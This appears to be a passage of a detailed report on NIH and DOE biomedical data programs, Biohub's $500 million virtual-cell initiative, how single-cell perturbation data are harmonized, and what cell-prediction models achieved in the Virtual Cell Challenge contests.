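The Human BioMolecular Atlas Program (HuBMAP) maps the cells of healthy organs. The NIH Common Fund's *Congressional Justification FY 2025* reported that it had produced just over 2,000 datasets. By November 2026 its public portal had more than 9,000, from over 500 donors, according to Harvard Medical School's *Most Comprehensive Atlas of Healthy Human Tissue Launched To Help Understand Disease*. The Cellular Senescence Network (SenNet) is mapping cells that have stopped dividing but remain active, in 18 human tissues and 19 mouse tissues. These cells accumulate as people age.

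Two other programs study DNA inside cells. The 4D Nucleome program measured how DNA folds in the nucleus and released nearly 2,000 datasets. This folding affects which genes are on. Somatic Mosaicism across Human Tissues (SMaHT) catalogs mutations found in only some of a person's cells.

The Library of Integrated Network-based Cellular Signatures (LINCS) is NIH's main program built around perturbing cells. Its best-known collection, from the Broad Institute, had about 1.3 million measurements by 2017, covering thousands of drugs and altered genes. To save money, the institute measured only 978 genes and used software to estimate most of the others. Each measurement is an average over a well of cells, usually from a cancer cell line, so it doesn't show how individual cells responded.

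Bridge to Artificial Intelligence (Bridge2AI) set out to make AI-ready data from the start. Three of its four data projects are about people's voices, intensive care and recovery from illness. The fourth, described in Bridge2AI's *CM4AI Dataset Documentation*, is mapping how the parts of human cells are arranged, using cell lines relevant to disease.

The Common Fund Data Ecosystem (CFDE) helps scientists find and combine data from the other programs, and keeps that data available after those programs end. It produces little data of its own. NIH awarded $8.5 million for one part of it, a data integration hub at the University of California San Diego and Mount Sinai's medical school, according to HealthITAnalytics' *NIH Award to Establish Data Integration Hub for Common Fund Programs*.

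Chris Kinsinger, NIH's assistant director for catalytic data resources, told a conference in September 2026 that the agency's data are "really hard to find", MeriTalk reported. Kinsinger said they are scattered across NIH's institutes and centers, some of which have a dozen or more separate resources. CFDE has brought about 15 such resources under common standards, including some that used to compete for the same awards. These standards mostly describe what each file contains. A scientist can use them to find every dataset on liver RNA, but the counts in those datasets remain as each program produced them.

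The table's budgets come from the 2025 document and NIH Common Fund's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* (2026). LINCS ended too early to have a budget line in either.

| Program | Fiscal 2023–25 ($ million) | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuBMAP | 98.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Funding ending, portal open |
| SenNet | 125.5 | 7.9 | 66.6 | Second stage proposed |
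| Bridge2AI | 111.0 | 1.3 | 13.8 | Second stage proposed |
| CFDE | 56.3 | 13.2 | 14.8 | Continuing on less money |
| 4D Nucleome | 56.5 | 0 | 0 | Ended |
| SMaHT | 79.4 | 68.7 | 0.4 | First stage closing |

The yearly figures vary widely, partly because NIH is moving toward paying for multiyear grants in full at the start. SenNet's request for 2027 includes money that its researchers would spend in later years. But the Common Fund as a whole is shrinking, from $685 million in fiscal 2025 to $572 million in 2026 and a requested $515 million in 2027.

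### What could add up to $500 million

There is no public list of what counts toward NIH's $500 million. The best clue is that the word "programs" links to the CFDE website in both Biohub's release and NIH's. CFDE's *Discover, Analyze, and Integrate NIH Common Fund Data* names 18 partner programs, including all those above except CFDE itself.

But the full list of 18 partners is too expensive to be the answer. Thirteen of them had their own lines in the fiscal 2023 budget and together received $336 million that year. Since they began, the 18 must have cost well over $1 billion in total, and Biohub would presumably have used that larger number.

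A narrower selection fits better. The six programs in the table received, in millions of dollars,

98.4 + 125.5 + 111.0 + 56.3 + 56.5 + 79.4 ≈ 527

over three years. (For 2024 this uses the amounts NIH planned under a stopgap budget, so the true total is probably a little different. It also leaves out $14.9 million for CFDE that NIH charged to another line in 2023.)

Other selections fit the $500 million total about as well. Fewer programs would be enough if each were counted from its first year, and a single year of spending on the National Library of Medicine would also reach it. The six programs show what $500 million of NIH spending on such data looks like, but nobody can tell from the total which programs it includes.

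### Atlases and perturbation data

Most of the programs in the table made atlases, which describe cells as scientists found them. Biohub also wants perturbation data. Tom Sercu, its vice president of AI and engineering, wants data from both "interventional and observational methods", according to GEN's *Virtual cells go multiscale to predict complex biology*.

An atlas rarely shows which gene controls which. Suppose that in a million healthy liver cells, genes A and B are always active together. Gene A may switch on gene B, gene B may switch on gene A, or a third gene may control both. All three explanations fit the atlas equally well, so a model trained on it can't reliably distinguish them. A single experiment that switches off gene A can rule out at least one, because gene B's activity will fall if A controls it and otherwise stay the same.

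Atlases are still useful because they show which types of cell exist, which genes each type uses, and how diseased tissue differs from healthy tissue. A model that has learned this may need fewer experiments to learn the rest, though how many fewer is an open question.

NIH does not appear to have counted how much of its data is of each kind, and the answer depends on the unit. One way is to go by money. Of the six programs in the table, only Bridge2AI clearly paid for a large perturbation dataset, which its cell-mapping project made by altering genes with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. The Bridge2AI's *CRISPR Perturbation Cell Atlas* datasheet lists NIH as the funder. If that project received a quarter of Bridge2AI's money, its share of the total is

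(111 ÷ 4) ÷ 527 ≈ 5 percent.

Even that is probably too high, since the project also paid for other kinds of measurement and Bridge2AI also paid for training and standards, but adding LINCS would raise it.

Counting single cells gives a similar answer. By late 2024, the largest public platform for such data had more than 93 million cells, nearly all of them undisturbed. The best-known academic perturbation dataset of the time, which covered most of the active genes in one cancer cell line, had about 2.5 million. With the smaller ones added, perturbed cells might have made up 5 percent of the public total, or somewhat more. (Not all of these cells came from NIH grants.)

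GEO looks different when counted by study. Comparing treated cells with untreated ones is among the most common experiments in biology, so a fair guess is that between a quarter and a half of GEO's studies include a deliberate change of some kind. Most of these studies tested one drug or one gene on a handful of samples. Together they could cover a very wide range of conditions, but someone would first have to make thousands of small datasets comparable.

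### Merging two liver datasets

In the made-up experiments from earlier, one laboratory switched off gene A in liver cells and another switched off gene D. Both measured RNA one cell at a time and deposited their tables and raw fragments. A curator now wants to combine the two deposits into one training set.

The curator starts with gene names. The first table has a gene called SEPT2 and the second has SEPTIN2. These are the same gene. The committee that names human genes renamed it around 2020 because Excel kept turning SEPT2 into a date. The curator replaces each name with a permanent identifier from Ensembl, a genome database. Albumin, for instance, becomes ENSG00000163631. Software converts most names without trouble. But Excel turns both MARCH1 and MARC1, two unrelated genes, into "1-Mar", and the curator can't always tell from the table alone which gene a row refers to.

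Next, the curator standardizes the labels for cell types. The first laboratory wrote "hepatocyte", the name of the liver's main working cell, and the second wrote "Hep_1" and "Hep_2". The curator gives all of them the code CL:0000182, which stands for hepatocytes in a shared vocabulary called the Cell Ontology. The second laboratory presumably meant something by the 1 and the 2, so a careful curator keeps the original labels in an extra column. The labels for the experiment itself need to be standardized in the same way, so that a model has a consistent record of which cells are controls and which gene is off in the others.

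The laboratories also counted RNA differently. A newly copied RNA contains stretches that the cell later cuts out. Only the second laboratory's software included fragments from those stretches, which raised its counts for gene B by a third. The curator downloads both sets of fragments from SRA and recounts them with the same program and the same version of the genome, which also fixes the "1-Mar" problem.

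Then the curator applies one rule for discarding damaged cells. A common rule removes cells in which a large share of the RNA comes from mitochondria, since a dying cell tends to lose its other RNA first. The cutoff has to suit the tissue, because healthy liver cells have many mitochondria and a cutoff designed for blood would discard many of these cells.

Two differences remain. The second laboratory sequenced its cells more deeply, counting 20,000 RNA molecules per cell compared with 10,000 in the first, so the curator scales every cell to 10,000. The untouched cells should then match, but gene B averages 40 in one laboratory and 60 in the other. This is probably a batch effect, a difference caused by how, when or by whom the cells were handled. Each laboratory kept untouched cells as a control, so the curator can divide each laboratory's results by its own control.

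| Average for gene B | First lab, untouched | First lab, gene A off | Second lab, untouched | Second lab, gene D off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 40 | 10 | 160 | 120 |
| Counted again | 40 | 10 | 120 | 90 |
| Per 10,000 molecules | 40 | 10 | 60 | 45 |
| Relative to control | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the published tables, gene B looks 12 times as active when gene D is switched off as when gene A is switched off. Most of that gap came from differences between the laboratories. After the repairs, the curator can see that switching off gene A cuts gene B's activity by three quarters, while switching off gene D cuts it by one quarter. A model can learn from both results.

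The last step is the least safe because it assumes that the batch effect multiplied the altered and untouched cells by the same amount, and that the gap between 40 and 60 came only from how the cells were handled. If the cells came from two different people, gene B may have been more active in the second person's liver, and the division would erase a real difference.

When the data cover thousands of genes and come from dozens of laboratories, curators leave this step to software that estimates the correction from the data, which carries the same risk. Luecken and colleagues tested 16 such methods in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (2022) and found a tradeoff between removing batch effects and keeping real biological variation. They also found that how researchers prepared the data affected how a method balanced the two.

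### What nobody can repair

If the second laboratory had never measured its untouched cells, the curator would have 45 for gene B and nothing to compare it with. Using the first laboratory's control of 40 would suggest that switching off gene D makes gene B slightly more active, when it actually makes gene B less active. Adding a dataset without its own control can therefore make a training set worse.

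The same problem arises whenever the samples for each condition come from a different laboratory. If one hospital supplied all the diseased livers and another all the healthy ones, no calculation can separate the effects of the disease from those of the hospital.

Missing descriptions can sometimes be recovered. A curator or an AI agent can look for a drug's dose in the published paper, and the authors may still have their notebooks. If nobody wrote the dose down, it can't be recovered. Some measurements were never made. Sequencing catches only part of a cell's RNA, so a gene with a count of zero may have been active, and scaling the counts leaves it at zero. Sequencing also destroys the cell, so the data can't show the same cell before and after a change, only altered cells and similar unaltered cells.

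The largest gap in the data for a virtual cell is the conditions that nobody tested. The merged liver data cover switching off gene A and gene D separately, but not switching off both at once or switching off either one in a neuron. Standardizing NIH's data can let scientists use more of the existing experiments, but filling these gaps takes new ones.

### What Biohub brings

Biohub has years of experience with the first steps of this work. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Biohub's founders, built CELLxGENE, a free platform where scientists share single-cell data. It held data on more than 93 million cells by late 2024, and Biohub now runs it.

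Contributors must follow a schema, a list of required fields and the values allowed in each. They state each cell's type, tissue, donor, disease and stage of life, and how it was measured, mostly in terms from shared vocabularies like the Cell Ontology. They use Ensembl identifiers for genes and supply unscaled counts. A program checks the file and reports fields that are missing or wrong. One field marks cells that the platform already has from another paper, so modelers can avoid training on the same cell twice.

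In the liver example, the schema would standardize the gene names and cell types but little else. CELLxGENE accepts the counts that each laboratory computed, so differences in counting software remain, as do batch effects. Contributors can enter "unknown" in several fields. The schema also suits atlases better than experiments. As of 2025, it did not require a drug's name or dose for every cell, and NIH's perturbation data would need both.

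Ambrose Carr, who runs Biohub's data team, has written that Biohub has to decide which datasets to start with, given the available technology, and how best to gather and share them. Before the October announcement, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative planned to harmonize public datasets with the goal of reaching billions of cell-level observations, according to R&D World. It also released a software package for comparing models on the same tests. It wanted scientists to share negative results, which journals seldom publish but which are especially useful here because a model also has to learn which changes do nothing.

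### Whether the cleanup improves models

Shared labels have clearly made some models possible. Fischer and colleagues (*scTab*, 2024) trained a model on 22.2 million human cells from CELLxGENE to recognize 164 cell types across the body, and its accuracy improved as they added data. They could hardly have done this if each laboratory had used its own names for the cell types.

More cells do not always help, though. For *Evaluating the role of pre-training dataset size and diversity on single-cell foundation model performance* (2024), DenAdel and colleagues trained several kinds of general-purpose cell model on different amounts of data, also drawn from a collection of 22.2 million cells. Performance tended to level off once the models had trained on a small fraction of the collection. This is compatible with scTab's result, because scTab learned from the labels and these models learned mostly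 from the counts. Together, the results suggest that careful labels may help more than another ten million undisturbed cells.

Neither team trained the same model on the same cells before and after harmonization, so neither measured its benefit directly. Few published studies seem to make that comparison for perturbation data either. The case for standardizing NIH's data therefore rests mainly on the reasoning in the liver example. That reasoning is strong for problems with gene names and for missing controls, which can make data unusable or misleading. It is weaker for batch correction, which can remove real biological differences along with the noise.

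The cleanup is also getting easier. The Human Cell Atlas, an international consortium, uses standard software to recount the raw data that laboratories send it. *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology* reports that its collection had reached 52.5 million cells from about 7,900 donors. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, went further with its scBaseCount collection. Its AI agents searched SRA for single-cell experiments and extracted their descriptions, and one software pipeline recounted the fragments. The first release covered more than 230 million cells from 21 species.

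Arc could do this without partnering with NIH because the fragments were already public. NIH's participation would add more where public files are not enough, because it can, for example, ask the scientists it funds for missing doses and controls or require better descriptions in future deposits.

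## 2022 to 2026: what cell models could predict, and Biohub's case for more data

DOE and NIH joined Biohub on the premise that much more data will make AI models of cells accurate. By late 2026 there was decent evidence that the right data improve these models. But nobody knew how much data an accurate model would need, and the best models were still bad at predicting responses that differ between cell types.

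### Biohub's bet on scale

Biohub (2026) wrote when it launched the Virtual Biology Initiative on April 29, 2026, that an accurate model of the cell would need "orders of magnitude more data than is currently available". Of the initiative's $500 million, $400 million would pay for new instruments and Biohub's own experiments, and $100 million would help outside researchers start a worldwide data-collection effort. Biohub called this "only the start" and asked other funders to join.

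In April, Alex Rives said that most current datasets covered about a billion cells and that Biohub hoped to collect at least ten times as many, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology*. In October he put current datasets at hundreds of millions of cells and the eventual need at trillions. He also told Reuters, in the story KSL published, that the partners wanted to fit decades of work into five years and that he expected accurate models within that time. That means a first dataset around October 2027 and accurate models by late 2031.

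The budget looks too small for trillions of cells. At one cent per cell, which would be cheap by 2026 standards, ten billion cells would cost $100 million and a trillion would cost $10 billion. The partners' funding for future work is about $1.3 billion, and much of it is for other things. The initiative could plausibly reach Rives's April target, but it could not measure a trillion cells unless costs fell a great deal. If accuracy requires trillions of cells, five years is probably too short.

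Rives's argument borrows from language models, whose errors fall fairly predictably as their training data grow. Researchers describe the pattern with a "scaling law":

error = a × N^(−α) + c

Here N is the amount of data (for instance, the number of cells), a is a constant, and c is the error that remains however much data the model gets. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks as N grows. If N grows 2,000-fold, from 500 million cells to a trillion, the rest of the error falls by about 90% if α is 0.3, but by only about 32% if α is 0.05.

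Rives told Axios that "the slope of the scaling law" for cells was still unknown. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) reports that researchers had paid the question "almost no attention". Without an answer, modelers can't tell whether their models are limited by data, computing power or measurement noise.

### When addition beat deep learning

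In 2022 Joseph Replogle and colleagues published the first genome-scale perturbation dataset, the collection of about 2.5 million cells mentioned earlier. They used Perturb-seq, a form of the mixed-dish experiment in which a tag in each cell shows which gene the biologists altered. In 2025 a California company released Tahoe-100M, which covers 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines treated with 379 drugs, most at several doses. Its release made perturbed cells a much bigger share of the public total. *CellChain* (2026) lists both datasets among the field's main resources.

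Meanwhile, several groups had trained foundation models, large general-purpose neural networks, on millions of mostly undisturbed cells. Some reported that their models could predict the effects of altering a gene. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models against methods simple enough to work out by hand.

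Their first test used an experiment in which biologists had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together, all in one leukemia cell line. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple method added the two single effects. If turning up one gene raises gene C by 3 units on a logarithmic scale and turning up another raises it by 2, the method predicts a rise of 5 for the pair. The simple method used no data from pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

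Addition fails when two genes interact, so a better model could outperform it in those cases. The team found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 measurements, about 4 percent. None of the deep models was better at finding them than a method that always predicts no change from untreated cells. For most genes, three of the models made the same prediction regardless of which genes the biologists had altered.

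In the second test, the models had to predict the effects of altering genes they had never seen altered. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response across the training experiments. A linear model did best when it had first learned from perturbation experiments in a different cell line. Learning first from atlases of undisturbed cells was only slightly better than starting from random numbers.

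This last result supports Biohub's emphasis on perturbation data but is less encouraging for NIH's contribution, since the Common Fund programs mostly made atlases. The study used only four datasets from two cell lines, and the models it tested are now old. But *Systema*, a separate evaluation on ten datasets, also found that predicting the average perturbed cell did about as well as three established methods.

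### How an average can score well

Suppose biologists switch off genes X, Y and Z in three separate dishes of the same cells and measure how the RNA counts of four other genes change.

| Gene switched off | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | +10 | −10 | −6 | 0 |
| Y | +10 | −10 | 0 | −6 |
| Z | +10 | −10 | +6 | +6 |
| Average | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Genes 1 and 2 respond the same way whichever gene is switched off, perhaps because losing any important gene stresses the cell. Only the responses of genes 3 and 4 show which gene it was.

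One hypothetical model has learned only the average, so it predicts +10, −10, 0 and 0 whichever gene is off. A second has learned all three patterns but predicts every change at twice its true size. One way to score them is by their average error per gene. Another is by correlation, which measures whether the predicted changes rise and fall together with the real ones. A third is to check which of the three measured rows each prediction is closest to.

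| Model | Average error | Correlation | Rows matched correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predicts the average | 2 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 1 of 3, by luck |
| Right patterns, double the size | 7 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |

The first model has a much lower average error than the second, whose error of 7 is the same as that of predicting no change. The first model also has a very high correlation, because the shared stress response dominates the numbers, but it would be useless to a biologist who wants to know what gene X does.

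Scoring predictions on total RNA counts instead of changes is even more misleading. Expression barely changes for most of a cell's 20,000 or so genes, so a prediction of no change correlates almost perfectly with the result. *The Delta Gap* (2026) makes this criticism and reports that a trivial linear method beat every deep model it tested on the Replogle data when only the changes were scored.

Other metrics favor deep learning. In *STRAND* (2026), a linear method scored 5.0, no better than chance, on a test of telling perturbations apart, while the paper's deep model scored 7.11 to 7.23. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models beat simple methods, and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. That advice seems right, because a drug company looking for a gene's distinctive effect might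 prefer the second model above, while one that needs to know the size of an effect could use neither.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, which built the scBaseCount collection, has run a public contest in each of the last two years. For the first, it reduced the activity of 300 genes in a line of human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. It released some of the results for training and kept the rest for testing. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

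Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model had a larger average error than a simple baseline. The rules didn't penalize teams for falling below the baseline, so the leaders ignored average error and worked on the other two metrics. One of those rewarded predictions that matched the right experiment, and a team showed that exaggerating every predicted change raised the score. The winners, from BioMap Research, combined a neural network with ordinary statistics because they had found that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines. Another entrant, the company Turbine, reached the top of the leaderboard during the contest with a plain regression model.

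Arc made the 2026 contest harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants had to predict responses to perturbation in six cell lines without having trained their models on perturbation data from those lines. For each line, they got only measurements of unperturbed cells and a list of genes. They could train on any other data they had. Arc used three of the lines for a live leaderboard and the other three for the final test.

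It also changed the scoring to an average of six metrics. On each one, predicting the average response scores 0 and repeating the real experiment scores 1, so the first model in the example above would score 0. The median score among the 1,458 teams on the live leaderboard was 0.071, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an account by one of the entrants.

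Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, won the final test with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The best score was therefore less than halfway between predicting the average response and repeating the experiment. It was still a real advance on a task with no training examples from the cells being tested.

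The leading teams relied mostly on existing data. Other laboratories had already measured how cells respond when a gene's activity is reduced, covering 277 of the 300 genes in one well-studied leukemia line and 298 in two other lines. At least the top five teams started with those measurements and adjusted them to suit the new cells. Xaira had its own large foundation model but combined the model's output with existing measurements and then corrected the result statistically.

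DeepTech深科技 also reported Arc's analysis of where the entries failed. When the same gene was turned off in different cell lines, the leading models predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the real responses had a similarity of 0.55. The models had learned what cells have in common much better than what makes each type different, though some of the gap may come from noise, which makes real measurements look less alike. The models also predicted too many effects. A typical experiment significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500 on the leaderboard cells. David Burke, an AI adviser to Arc, said that current models added little to what a direct measurement in another cell line already shows.

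Burke's judgment may be slightly harsh. *OCCAM* (2026) compares a new deep model with that kind of borrowing, scoring how well each could tell perturbations apart in a cell line left out of training. The model scored 0.749 in the leukemia line and 0.644 in the stem cells, against 0.709 and 0.569 for borrowed measurements. But it predicted the size of the changes poorly. In the stem cells, all five deep models tested had average errors at least ten times as large as those from predicting no change. Like the second model in the example, they predicted useful patterns at the wrong scale.

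### Whether more data helped

The contest offers some support for Biohub's case for more data. Illumina used its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of switching genes off in more than 200 cell lines, and finished 0.105 ahead of FlowState. The next six teams were within 0.02 of one another. Illumina (2026) credited the atlas in the headline of its announcement. That explanation is plausible, but Illumina sells the machines that make such data, and its statistical methods also differed from its rivals'.

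Two teams below Illumina got nearly the same score with very different resources. Xaira had trained its model, X-Cell, on more than 37 million cells, including private data. X-Cell has up to 4.9 billion parameters, and GEN called it the first demonstration of a scaling law for virtual cells. FlowState, a pair of researchers with no laboratory or foundation model, gathered 222 public datasets from 128 studies, covering 86 cell types and conditions, and put a lot of work into making them comparable. FlowState beat Xaira by less than 0.01, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion about either method. But two researchers with well-organized public data could evidently compete with a company that had spent years producing its own.

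Wang and colleagues' account suggests that other things can matter as much as data. Under human direction, their AI agents raised an entry's leaderboard score from 0.104 to 0.234 over 34 days, at a cost of about $7,700. The largest single gain, 0.045, came from predicting the size of each response separately from its direction. That step became possible only after the researcher noticed that one of the six metrics had been stuck at zero, which hid any progress on size. Late in the campaign, the agents added new public datasets and retrained on more cell lines, and the score rose by less than 0.02. This doesn't show that data matter less, because gains usually get harder as a score rises and nobody varied the amount of data while holding the rest constant.

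Larger models are not reliably better either. *PerturbDiff* (2026) tested its model at several sizes and levels of computing power, and more computing power did not always improve the results.

The number of cells is probably a poor measure of how useful the data is. A model trained on data from 50 types of cell with a gene switched off can learn how the response varies between types, which it couldn't learn from 50 times as many cells of one type. *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale*, a position paper, argues that the main problem is too few kinds of cells and conditions. The 2026 contest results fit that view, since the models failed mostly on differences between cells. A program that repeatedly measured the easy cell lines could meet a target of ten billion cells and still add little of the missing variety.

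### What the agencies could fix

If the problem is that too few conditions have been tested, solving it will require new perturbation experiments in many types of human cell, including cells that are hard to grow. DOE's pledge includes "data collection", but its autonomous laboratories are built for microbes, and it has not said publicly how much it will spend on these experiments. NIH could help sooner by harmonizing data from the many small experiments in its archives. FlowState's result suggests this is worth the effort, but it would only help with conditions that someone has already tested.

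Some researchers think the field has been collecting the wrong kind of data. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* argues that a cell also has a shape, a location, a history and a function, none of which appears in a list of RNA counts. DOE is best suited to supply the missing data, because its instruments measure proteins, metabolites and the structures inside cells. Biohub's own $400 million is also largely for new kinds of measurement. But the contests score only RNA, so they can't show whether a model that also learned from proteins or images would be better, and no large test seems to have settled the question. Collecting these other kinds of data would be a reasonable gamble for DOE.

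Noise is a separate problem. If a gene has one RNA copy for every ten cells, a sample of 400 cells contains about 40 copies, and that number typically varies by about 6, or 16 percent, by chance. A real change of 10 percent would be indistinguishable from this variation. Sampling 10,000 cells reduces the variation to about 3 percent, but a million cells then cover 100 experiments instead of 2,500.

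Differences in how deeply laboratories sequence their cells, and in how many cells they sample, can also mislead modelers. One of Wang and colleagues' improvements raised their official score but lowered their own practice score, and they traced the disagreement to sequencing depth. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) found that prediction methods that worked within one gene-switching experiment failed to transfer to others, and that the number of cells sampled confounded the results. DOE's robots could make new experiments more consistent if DOE adapted them to human cells, but NIH can only partly correct for such differences in old data.

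Better metrics would cost far less than new instruments. Arc improved its contest a good deal in one year, with help from Nvidia. The expensive part of a fair test is the hidden experiments. Either agency could pay for some of these in cell types that matter for disease, but neither has announced that it will.

The design of the models may also limit their predictions. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) found that foundation models retain little information specific to each perturbation, and that a model designed to capture it did better. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that outperformed three well-known deep models on unseen cell lines. DOE's supercomputers would let more university researchers try new designs, but the contest results give little reason to think that training the existing designs for longer would be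 enough.

Researchers could use Biohub's first dataset to test the premise directly. They could train versions of one model on a tenth, a third and all of the data, and score each version on cell types it had never seen. They could then repeat the test with a fixed number of cells and a varying number of cell types. On Rives's timetable, they could start in late 2027, when DOE's pledge would have about four years left.

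## November 2025 to July 2026: the Genesis Mission takes in biology and NIH

The Genesis Mission, through which DOE made its pledge to the Biohub effort, initially had little connection to medicine. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), lists six priority fields, none of which is health: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Eight months later, the White House put health at the top of a new list of challenges and NIH joined the program. The Biohub announcement came 11 weeks after that.

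### Deadlines but no budget

Trump made the energy secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for the mission inside DOE and gave his own science adviser, Michael Kratsios, general leadership across the government. DOE therefore runs its own part of the mission but can't order NIH to contribute. Wright could delegate the daily work to a senior political appointee, and Darío Gil now has that job.

The mission's best-known aim, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", is not in the order but comes from a DOE press release, as McKenzie (2025) reported. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year, but DOE does not seem to have explained how it will measure productivity. By July 2026 the White House was describing the aim as doubling "R&D output". Productivity is output per dollar or per scientist, so a government could double output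 by spending twice as much without raising productivity. Higher spending looks unlikely for now, because Kratsios told Congress in July that federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

The order gave Wright a series of deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it.

| Days | Date | What DOE had to do |
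| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 | February 22 | Identify computers, storage and networks for the mission |
| 120 | March 24 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add other organizations' data |
| 240 | July 22 | Review robotic laboratories |
| 270 | August 21 | Try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge |
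| 365 | November 24 | Report to the president on progress |

The plan included other agencies' data from the beginning. Kratsios had to work out with each agency how to bring in its "appropriate and available" data, as far as the law allowed. NIH kept a similar limit in October, when it offered to help standardize "appropriate datasets".

Trump also told DOE to write standard agreements for working with outside organizations, covering data use, model sharing and the ownership of inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. One option in the order is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and data to a joint project but can't pay its partner. Such an agreement would suit the Biohub partnership if DOE does its share of the work on its own machines.

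The security rules are stricter than most biologists are used to. Outside collaborators must pass vetting before they use the mission's data, models or computers, and must follow the rules on classified, private and export-controlled material. These checks make sense for nuclear data but would be a nuisance for cell data meant for anyone to download. The order allows for open datasets, so DOE could release cell data to everyone and still vet people who want to use its supercomputers.

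AIP noted that the order came with no money. The order repeats seven times that the work depends on available appropriations, and the only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which DOE pays. Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House science committee, credited the July 2025 tax and spending law with "helping to kickstart Genesis".

### One dataset's path through the platform

The order's main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect DOE's computers, instruments, data and AI models so that scientists can use them together. Two projects are building much of the platform. The American Science Cloud stores, moves and processes data. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, builds models and sets standards for the data that go into them.

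Suppose a cryo-electron microscope at SLAC spends a year imaging frozen liver cells, half of them with gene A switched off, and produces the 350 terabytes estimated earlier. A biologist wants to use the images to train a model to pick out small proteins in crowded cells, which current software does badly.

The images would stay in the data center at SLAC, one of the cloud's infrastructure partners. The cloud is a shared layer over machines that the laboratories continue to own, and the Department of Energy's *ModCon AIExpo* (2026) describes it as "not centralized servers". The first step is therefore to list the images in the cloud's catalog, with a record of what they contain and where they are. ModCon has people for this work. The DOE Office of Science calls them "data detectives", and their job is to find out what data the laboratories have.

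The images then need preparation. ModCon is writing common practices for AI-ready data and building AI tools that do some of this preparation. For these images, someone would have to record the tilt angles, pixel size and electron dose in the same way for every slice, mark which slices came from untouched cells, and attach any expert labels. This resembles merging the two liver datasets, and missing information would be just as hard to recover.

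Next the biologist logs in, and the cloud checks who they are, what data they may see and how much computer time is available. If the files included a donor's DNA, DOE could keep them in a secure enclave, a closed environment where approved users can analyze data but can't copy it elsewhere.

DOE's research network, ESnet, carries the images to Oak Ridge. At 100 gigabits a second, a speed such networks reach, moving 350 terabytes would take about eight hours. The biologist trains the model on Frontier and tests it on slices left out of the training data, perhaps with help from ModCon's evaluation team. The finished model goes into a second catalog. Another laboratory can then fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on a small dataset of its own, such as images of neurons. Argonne is developing a service to run finished models on request, so that small laboratories won't need their own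 processors.

Parts of this design were still unfinished in March 2026, when a DOE group was working out how to vet users and other teams were designing the data services. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) promised access to AI models, agent software and supercomputers to that summer's award winners, so at least part of the platform was presumably working by then. Cataloging and preparing the data will probably be the slow steps for biology, because they depend on people who know how each experiment was done.

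The computing is growing very fast. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* describes two machines for Argonne: Equinox, with 10,000 graphics processors, and Solstice, with 100,000. NVIDIA rates Solstice at 5,000 exaflops, or 5 × 10²¹ operations a second. That rating is for the low-precision arithmetic that many AI models use, so it isn't comparable with Frontier's. At a tenth of the rated speed, the training run that would take an exascale machine two weeks would take

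1.2 × 10²³ ÷ (5 × 10²⁰) = 240 seconds.

Real training would need some higher-precision arithmetic and would take longer, but computing would be even less of a limit than on Frontier.

### From $320 million to more than $5 billion

DOE announced the mission's first awards on December 10, 2025. They totaled $320 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), with funding from the July tax law and DOE's other appropriations. The money went to the cloud, ModCon, 14 robotics and automation projects (including OPAL), and 37 awards for preparing data and building models.

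Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, calculates that the cloud received $40 million and ModCon $30 million, so less than a quarter of the package went to the platform's two main parts. Another $79 million went to SciDAC, a scientific computing program that DOE started in 2001, and $16 million to DIII-D, an even older fusion experiment. Lockwood concludes that DOE was relabeling money it already had. He may overstate this, since money for an old program can fund new work, but the $320 million clearly wasn't all new.

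In February 2026 DOE published 26 challenges, six more than the order required. The challenge most closely related to cells was "Scaling the Biotechnology Revolution", which is about making fuels, chemicals and other products from living things.

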